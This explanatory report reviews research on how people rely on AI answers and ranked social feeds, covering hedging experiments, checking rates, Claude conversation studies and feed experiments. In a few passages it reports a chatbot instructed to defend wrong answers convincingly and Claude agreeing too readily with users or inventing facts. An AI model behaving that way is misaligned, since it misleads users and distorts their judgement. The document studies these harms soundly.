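Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many earlier explanations made no difference because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five maze-solving studies with 731 participants.

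In each maze, a simulated AI named one of four exits as the true one, and it was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall somewhere. The highlighting made checking much faster, because people could follow the coloured line and look for a wall instead of solving a large maze themselves.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no clear difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, which people could solve more easily by themselves. Later studies found less overreliance when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. The result about money also fits the formula, since checking is more worthwhile when a mistake loses more money.

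Mistakes in a highlighted route are easy to see, whereas a paragraph defending a wrong answer can read smoothly. Kim (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which also gave them something to notice. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the highlighted route might be a calculation with every step written out, or a quotation placed next to the claim it supports. A reader can compare a quotation with a claim in seconds, though this won't show whether the quoted source is right.

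### Telling people which answers to doubt

A chatbot could also save its users effort by marking the answers it is least sure of. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered medical questions. Some had a fictional AI search engine, and all could consult other sources. When the AI began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and answered more accurately. But according to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people who had the AI still looked things up less often and answered less accurately than people without it.

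The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 88% is not. A chatbot with a 95% chance of being right could truthfully say it was not 100% sure, and almost nobody would rely on its answer. Hedging every answer would thus replace overreliance with underreliance. Hedges help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

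Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources, some combination of these, or none of them.

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. People who saw a sign that the chatbot's confidence was high rated the answer at 3.77, and those who saw a sign that it was low rated it at 3.62. Seeing high rather than low confidence therefore raised ratings about as much as the answer being right did. The kind of indicator made little difference, and the indicators'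 effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

In this experiment, the researchers set the confidence indicator to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right, so it gave participants no information about accuracy. In a real product, an accurate indicator could help people decide which answers to check. The experiment can't show whether people would use it that way, because participants rated a screenshot and had nothing to look up.

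Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. A "high confidence" label would lead that person to skip checking, even if the company meant it only as a rough estimate.

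### What careful users did differently

Page visits show whether people looked elsewhere but reveal little about how they handled the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people, most of them students, as they worked with a chatbot instructed to make mistakes.

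The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and counted how many appeared in participants' work. For the survival tasks, they compared each person's ranking with and without the chatbot. They then used software to group similar sequences of participants' actions and looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low.

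| Behaviour | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Read the instructions or article before turning to the chatbot | Did not show this early reading pattern |
| Copying during the travel task | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Ranking survival items | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked several items on their own | Went back to the chatbot for each item |
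| Editing the summary | Changed particular words and sentences | Moved large blocks of text with little editing |

Some of the people with low overreliance had a rough answer in mind before they read the chatbot's. One rewrote the chatbot's responses to fit what they wanted to say, then used the chatbot to count words and fix grammar. Another asked it what conditions on the moon were like, then worked out the ranking alone.

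Some of these patterns are nearly the same as the outcome being measured. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing three planted errors will hand in all three unless they edit it, so frequent pasting naturally went with overreliance. With an accurate chatbot, pasting would be a quick way to finish. The early reading is more informative because it came before people could have copied anything. But the people who read first may have been more careful or known more to begin with, so the study can't show that making others do the same would help them.

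The groups were also small, and the software initially found 154 of them, so some patterns may not reappear in another study. The time limit may have forced people to take shortcuts. The researchers had also told them to use the chatbot, which makes copying more likely than if people could choose how to work.

The fifth pattern was a long pause followed by a question to the chatbot. It appeared in a group of nine people with high overreliance, so pausing to think was not enough to protect them. The chatbot had ranked matches high on the list for the moon, and one person asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The objection was correct, since a match can't burn without oxygen, but the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its ranking with convincing reasons. One participant who disagreed with the chatbot wrote afterwards that they had discussed their reasons with it and it had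 convinced them.

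## What people do in everyday use and what they say they do

Browsing histories and chat logs show how people behave outside experiments, when they have their own reasons for asking a question. Surveys can also cover thoughts and habits, but the answers depend on respondents' memory and honesty.

### Clicks on the sources of a search summary

Google puts an AI-written summary above the ordinary results of many searches, with links to some of the pages it draws on. In March 2025, 900 US adults let researchers track their browsing for Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced a summary.

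| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a page that was not among the results.

The two columns cover different kinds of search. A summary appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a statistical model that allowed for the length and wording of each search and for each person's general tendency to click. People were still less likely to click when there was a summary. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of clicking a result were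 47% lower with a summary for a two-word search, and about 21% lower for a ten-word question. The second figure is rough because the model estimates parts of it imprecisely.

The model can't control for what people wanted from a search. Someone who searches for the number of grams in an ounce needs one figure, and a summary can supply it, while someone looking for their bank's login page has to click. If Google shows summaries mostly for the first kind of search, people will click less on results pages with summaries even if the summaries don't change anyone's behaviour. Chapekis and colleagues therefore don't claim that summaries caused the difference.

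People also varied a great deal in their tendency to click. Someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. This resembles the difference between habitual checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, although most clicks in Pew's data were probably attempts to find something rather than to check it.

### What a missing click can mean

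The 1% figure does not show that people believe whatever they read in the summary, because they can check it without clicking on a source. Suppose someone searches for whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and reads in the summary that they should avoid it. They may recognise the advice from their leaflet, or read the short extracts under the ordinary results. They may run a second search, which Pew recorded as continuing to search Google. They may also leave the browser and phone a pharmacist, which Pew recorded as the end of a session because it treated a session as over after five seconds away from the browser.

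Without a summary, people often have to open a page to get any answer at all, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how often they checked an answer. The lower click rate on pages with summaries therefore can't show that people check less than they used to.

Pew probably missed some clicks as well. It determined which March searches had produced summaries by repeating them in April, when Google may have shown something different. It also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary. These problems add some uncertainty, but Pew is unlikely to have missed many people who regularly open the sources. Yazan and colleagues' participants rarely opened the chatbot's links either, even though they had a direct reason to look things up.

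The browsing data are from early 2025, and AI summaries have spread since then. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's July 2025 figure of more than 2 billion users worldwide, and the number has since grown. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were unsure whether they had. Newer figures on clicking come mostly from surveys, and people who can't tell which part of the page is the summary are unlikely to report accurately how often they click its links.

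### What users write back to a chatbot

A chat log can show whether a user challenged an answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Another Claude model recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use, three of which concern judging the chatbot's work.

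In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users judged Claude's work less often in these conversations:

| What the user did | All conversations | Claude made an artifact | Claude made no artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noted that context might be missing | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
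| Checked facts that mattered | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Anthropic reports differences of 5.2, 3.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The last means that users checked facts about 40% less often when Claude had made an artifact.

Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, since appearance and function matter more in a web page than in a legal analysis. Users may also test the result elsewhere. A programmer learns more from running Claude's code and seeing it crash than from asking Claude whether the code is correct, but only the question appears in the chat log.

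Users refined their requests after the first version in 94.1% of conversations with an artifact and 84.5% of those without one. When there was an artifact, they also gave more instructions at the start about goals, format and examples. This fits with users judging the work by whether it did what they wanted, which doesn't always require asking about facts or reasoning.

Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined their requests and in 3.2% of the rest. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back on anything that seems wrong. That may be good advice, but these figures can't show that longer conversations make people more critical. Questioning an answer is one way of refining it, so the two would be correlated even if longer conversations had no such effect.

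The 8.7% figure is also a poor estimate of how often users verify answers. People who look up a claim and find that Claude was right have no reason to tell Claude, but those who find a mistake may come back and ask for a correction, so a chat log will contain more of the checks that uncovered errors than of those that confirmed the answer. It may also contain weak checks, such as asking Claude whether it is sure. The sample also left out brief exchanges, so it doesn't include people who asked one question and left.

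Anthropic studied its own product, using its own models as judges, and other researchers can't repeat the work because they don't have the conversations. It is somewhat reassuring that the results aren't especially flattering to the company or its users. But Claude's users in January 2026 were probably more comfortable with AI than most people, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Conversations that could distort a person's judgement

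The three behaviours in the table make most sense when an answer has facts or reasoning to examine. But many people ask chatbots what a friend meant by a message, whether they behaved badly, or what to write to someone they love. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how such conversations might lead people away from reality or from their own values in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

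They looked for three kinds of distortion, and distinguished the potential for distortion from signs that it had happened:

| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
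| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Suppose a woman describes her partner's short replies, and the chatbot tells her that he is clearly a narcissist. The chatbot can't know this, so the conversation could distort her beliefs whether or not she accepts the claim. Her beliefs are actually distorted only if she accepts the claim and it is false. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't observe either condition, so they looked for indirect signs. For beliefs, these included acting on a false idea. For actions, they included regret, as when users who had sent a message drafted by the chatbot later wrote that "it wasn't me".

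The last two columns can't be divided to find how often severe potential leads to harm, because the researchers also looked for signs of distortion in conversations with moderate potential, which the third column excludes. They say their estimates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following the chatbot may never return to say so.

But when a problem is this rare, even a few false alarms can inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would amount to 0.05% of conversations. When Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human judges, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but a classifier could do that and still often confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

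Some subjects were much riskier than others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks about their marriage.

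The chatbot most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user too readily, and next most often by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer. It invented facts less often. Looking things up wouldn't help much with most of these problems, because there is no published record of what a partner was thinking. The woman in the example could ask her partner, or a friend who knows them both.

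Users seemed to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users often give such ratings before they have seen the results of the advice, and those who send feedback may be unusual. Still, the finding suggests that training a chatbot mainly to please users in the moment could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

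### What people say about checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described up to three real tasks and said whether they had done any critical thinking for each one. They said yes for 555 of the 936 tasks (59%).

The researchers first explained critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email, the accuracy of code, or possible bias in data. These examples helped people understand the question, but may also have encouraged them to remember such behaviour. The term also covered much more than verification. One teacher changed her request after noticing that an AI-generated picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers. She didn't have to test a factual claim to do this. In their written comments, 114 of the 319 people described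 comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described examining the sources that the AI cited.

In a survey by Lee and colleagues, people reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were more confident in the AI, and more where they were confident in their own ability. The researchers worry that confidence in AI may weaken independent problem-solving. The pattern could also be reasonable, since checking is less worthwhile when the AI is rarely wrong and easier for someone who knows the subject. The survey didn't test whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't show whether people's confidence in it was justified.

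University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a much larger survey, reports that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), and its results on work come from more than 32,000 people in 47 countries.

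When asked how often at work they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% of respondents chose "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% an answer from "sometimes" to "very often". The 66% figure therefore includes people who rarely did it. It should include even a careful employee who did it only once, for something as minor as a party invitation.

In the same survey, about 56% said they verified the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it. This is consistent with the 66%, since someone can check most answers and still let some through. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that most employees have failed to evaluate AI output or that most usually verify it.

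More than half of the employees (56%) also said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, though 25% said this happened only rarely. They were not asked how many mistakes the AI had prevented. More than half of employees in organisations that use AI reported benefits such as greater efficiency and better access to accurate information.

F-Secure (2026), which sells security software, reports that 29.9% of chatbot users regularly check the answers, 34.6% do so only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never do. Nearly nine in ten said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Warren and colleagues also asked the AI users in their survey how far they agreed with statements about their habits. Average agreement was 3.41 out of 5 for often double-checking answers and 3.12 for not fact-checking unless something seemed obviously false. Many users evidently agreed somewhat with both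 statements.

Surveys of AI users leave out people who trust chatbots too little to use them. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and a majority of those non-users gave possible inaccuracies as a reason. Some of them may be missing answers that would have helped, but chat logs and surveys about whether users check answers won't show this.

### Surveys about clicking on links

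Survey answers about clicking links are easier to compare with browsing records because they describe a specific action. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries. Among people who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to its sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

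The institute describes these figures as broadly in line with Pew's tracking data, but the two are hard to reconcile. If everyone saw the same number of summaries, and a third of people clicked on even half of theirs while the rest never clicked, the overall rate would be about 17%, far above the 1% Pew found. The studies cover different countries and months, but that probably can't account for so large a gap. Some people may have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary, which Pew's panel clicked on in 8% of visits.

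Of those who trusted AI search answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots were less likely to look things up elsewhere. Both results can be true if people mostly click a summary's links to read more about what they already believe, while those who distrust summaries skip them and go straight to other pages. The institute also suggests that people who click may come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

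A survey figure can also change tenfold depending on which group it covers. Amy Ross Arguedas's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that about 4% of all respondents in 27 countries said they always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots. Press Gazette, citing the same research, reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news said this. Both figures can be right, because only about one respondent in ten had used a chatbot for news in the past week. PPC Land presented the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which made those users seem far less likely to click through than they said they were.

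### Why the records and the surveys disagree

| Evidence | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing records (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Chat logs (Anthropic) | Checking facts within the chat | 8.7% of conversations |
| Survey (Reuters Institute) | Always or often clicking links in AI search answers | 33% of people who had seen one |
| Survey (F-Secure) | Regularly checking chatbot answers | 29.9% of users |
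| Survey (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Verifying accuracy most of the time or always | 56% of employees who use AI |
| Survey (Lee and colleagues) | Any critical thinking | 59% of tasks described |

Memory probably accounts for some of the gap. Looking something up is easier to remember than accepting an answer, because it takes more time and effort and may turn up a surprise. Chatbot users may also remember checks they never made, much as pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues remembered signs that had not been there. Lee and colleagues also let people choose which tasks to describe, and catching the AI's mistake makes a better story than copying its answer.

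People may also present themselves as more careful than they are. Nearly nine in ten believe that checking is their own responsibility, so admitting that they don't do it is slightly embarrassing. The University of Melbourne and KPMG kept their survey anonymous, and many people admitted to careless use, but the researchers warn that people may still have understated it.

Some of the missing checks probably happened where the researchers couldn't see them, such as on another device, in a conversation with a colleague, or in the person's own head. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) tried to capture more of these by having people keep diaries of how they looked for information with ChatGPT or Google. It counted checks against a person's existing knowledge as well as against other sources, but still found only seven cases of checking accuracy in the 98 entries analysed from the ChatGPT group. People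 may not have written down every check, but this result makes it less likely that unseen checks explain the whole gap.

The studies also counted different things. The teacher who noticed the missing soap dispensers did some critical thinking by Lee and colleagues' definition, but she would not have been counted under Pew's method. Among the people Warren and colleagues surveyed, the most common ways of checking were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other internet users had said. Only reviewing the sources would necessarily involve the chatbot's links, and people can do that without opening any of them.

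The records and the surveys could differ even if everyone remembered perfectly and told the truth, because most of the surveys count people while the records count visits or conversations. Suppose 30 people each ask a chatbot five questions a week and check half of the answers, while 70 people each ask 50 questions and check none. A survey would find that 30% of people check regularly, but people would check only about 2% of all the answers. Something like this may be happening, because the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees who used AI more often also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.46), and more trusting people seem to check less.

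A low rate of checking may still be sensible if people check the answers that matter. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. For example, someone might ask 99 questions about films and recipes and one about warfarin. If they check only the warfarin answer, they verify 1% of the answers, but they are safer than someone who checks half of the film answers and takes the drug without checking.

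## Letting a feed choose what to see

People scrolling a feed may come away with a false belief even if every post they read was true. They usually haven't asked a question, so they don't have a specific answer to check, as someone who asks a chatbot about warfarin does.

Suppose a city had 500 burglaries last year and 400 this year. A resident's feed shows 20 accurate posts about this year's burglaries and none about the decline. The resident concludes that burglary is getting worse and spends $600 on an alarm. Checking the posts would only confirm that those burglaries happened. To find the mistake, the resident would have to check the yearly totals, which they are unlikely to do unless they notice that they have formed a belief about the trend.

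An error is also harder to define in a selection than in an answer. The same 20 posts could be useful to a neighbour who wants to know which streets to avoid. The formula for when to check an answer starts with the chance that the answer is wrong, but for a feed that chance is undefined until somebody decides what they want from it.

### From clicks to an order

A typical feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, a weighted sum of the chances that the user will like a post, reply to it and so on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe the system that Twitter (now X) used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

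Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a two-minute stay 5, and the software has three posts to put in order:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a two-minute stay | Engagement score | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 4% | 6% | 0.75 | −0.4 |
| A friend's new job | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| A change to the user's bus route | 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.21 | 0.5 |

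The insult scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.75 and goes to the top, followed by the friend's job and the bus route. The last column shows the user's predicted answer when asked whether they want to see posts like this, where 1 is yes, 0 is indifferent and −1 is no. Ranking by that column puts the friend's job first, the bus route second and the insult last. A user who reads two posts and closes the app will miss the bus change under the first ranking and the insult under the second.

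The user's response then affects later rankings. If they reply to complain about the insult, the software records a reply. If that raises the predicted chance of a reply to the next insult from 4% to 6%, the next insult's score rises to 0.95. Companies record replies all the time but seldom learn what users say they want, according to Milli and colleagues, so engagement remains the main signal.

### What users know about the ranking

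A decade ago, many people didn't know that software filtered their feeds. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, showed 40 Facebook users the posts that Facebook had left out of their feeds. More than half had been unaware of the filtering, according to *The Ranking Effect* (2025). Some had blamed themselves for missing posts by scrolling too fast. Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know* quotes one who had never seen a friend's posts, although the friend had been posting all along, and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

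Participants were upset when the missing posts came from close friends and family. But most were satisfied with their feeds by the end of the study. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before learning of the filtering. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

More people probably know about ranking now, but they can know about it without noticing it. Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* reports that 42% of the 3,351 people surveyed in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain in 2025 said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Half said algorithms save them time and bring them relevant content.

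People may underestimate how much the order of a feed affects them. *The Ranking Effect* found that people favoured higher-ranked posts without necessarily realising that rank influenced them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, tracked people's eye movements and found that an article's position in a feed substantially changed how long they spent on it.

Some users hold what researchers call the "news-finds-me" belief: they don't need to look for news because anything important will reach them. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites evidence that social media lowered political knowledge through this belief, though several other causal studies in the review found that digital media increased knowledge. A meta-study cited in *How incidental and intentional news exposure in social media* found that social media use had no effect on what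 people actually knew about politics.

On average, relying on a feed for news doesn't seem to make people much less informed, but it may not inform them much either. *Informed participation?* found that people who read quality newspapers or watched public broadcasters' news knew more about politics, while getting news from social media was not linked to political knowledge. These are correlations, and people who already follow politics may prefer newspapers.

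### Algorithmic complacency

In a February 2025 video, Alec Watson of the YouTube channel Technology Connections argued that people have become less deliberate about what they read and watch. anderegg.ca's *Algorithms are breaking how we think* (2025) summarises his argument that fewer people look for things themselves and more let software control what comes next. Watson calls this "algorithmic complacency" and warns that it means "surrendering your agency in ways you may not realize" (quoted in *Algorithmic Age*).

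This differs a little from the complacency that researchers have studied in users of automation. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot still knows where the plane should go, but a viewer who has stopped choosing may not know what they want to see, and so may have nothing to compare the feed with.

According to the video, only about 3% of the views on Watson's channel came from YouTube's subscriptions page, which lists new videos from the channels a person has chosen to follow. The other views don't necessarily reflect complacency, since people also arrive through searches and links, and a subscriber may see a new video on the home page first.

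Broader surveys show a similar pattern. IBC reports Ofcom figures showing that the share of adult social media users in the UK who actively post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49% in the latest survey, while the share exploring new websites fell from 70% to 56%. The fall in exploring new websites is closer to Watson's point, since people may post less because they have become more careful about what they make public, as some told Ofcom.

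Feeds also show fewer posts from people users know than they once did. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, analysed thousands of posts on five platforms and found that only 18% of the top posts came from someone the user knew (Quinn, *Influencers and Ads Make Up 64% of Some Users' Social Feeds*).

In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, Marichal (2025) treats letting a feed choose what to see as something like a bargain. Political theorists explain obedience to a state by what citizens get in return, and Marichal asks in the same way why people hand over their "curational autonomy". If it is a bargain, whether it is a good one depends partly on how the ranking affects the people who accept it.

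### Switching the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

The largest test took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed (newest posts first) for three months, while others kept the ranked feed. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published, according to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* from the University of Texas at Austin.

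People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut daily use by about a fifth. Some people with the chronological feed moved to other platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

The chronological feed also changed the content people saw on Facebook. It reduced uncivil posts by 43%, but increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Untrustworthy sources normally made up only 2.6% of the feed, so the last increase was small in absolute terms.

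None of this detectably changed how much people knew about politics, how extreme their positions were, or how hostile they felt towards the other party and its supporters (affective polarisation). The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect on hostility of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a larger one over that period.

In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, again without changing their attitudes. In another, the team reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

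### Switching the ranking on at X

Removing a ranked feed after years of use may not reveal what the ranking did when people first got it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid 4,965 active US users to spend seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the ranking on for some of them.

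| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the ranking on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off had no significant effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

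Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that such effects are small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used ranked feeds for years. That could mean the effect keeps growing. The table gives a little evidence against this, since people who had just switched to the ranked feed ended up about where its long-standing users already were. But the two groups differed to begin with, so the comparison is rough.

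Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in the ranked one. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both.

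The researchers attribute the lopsided result to the ranked feed introducing people to conservative activists, whom some of them chose to follow. Turning the ranking off doesn't unfollow those accounts, so their posts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the ranking on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

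### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept X's ranked feed but varied how much hostile political content participants saw. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The feed stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others.

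Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers say these changes are comparable to roughly three years of growth in hostility between US parties. The 2.1-degree estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

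Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but their emotions in the final survey did not differ significantly. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension on their experience of X. This is probably a better measure of awareness than a survey question about algorithms, because these people knew they were in a study and most still missed the change.

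### Why the experiments disagree

The results of Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both teams found no change in political attitudes when they switched a ranked feed off. Only Gauthier and colleagues also switched one on, and they found that this did affect political attitudes. Neither team found a change in affective polarisation.

The accounts people had followed may explain why switching the ranked feed on had a different effect from switching it off. Or people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. They were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The result held when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Facebook in 2020 and X under Elon Musk in 2023 also had different owners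 and different posts to choose from.

Piccardi and colleagues probably changed people's feelings about the other party because they made a large change to one thing. Participants in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts. Switching a feed from ranked to chronological changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more political ones.

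All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a ranking system rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write them, and those posts will then reach people with chronological feeds too. An experiment on individual users can't detect that, so a null result doesn't show how much ranking has affected a country's politics.

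### The case for letting software choose

Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day could see 1,500 posts a day, but the typical participant in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw 94. If that person looks once, at nine in the evening, and sees 94 posts, a chronological feed will show them only what people have posted since about half past seven. An account that posts 50 times a day will get ten times as much space as one that posts five times. The newest-first rule is easy to understand, but it favours accounts that post often or have posted recently.

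A good ranking could find a friend's post about a new job among 1,500 posts, even if the friend posted it early in the day. People also seem to find ranked feeds more engaging. When Gauthier and colleagues switched participants from X's chronological feed to its ranked one, 82% of them used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

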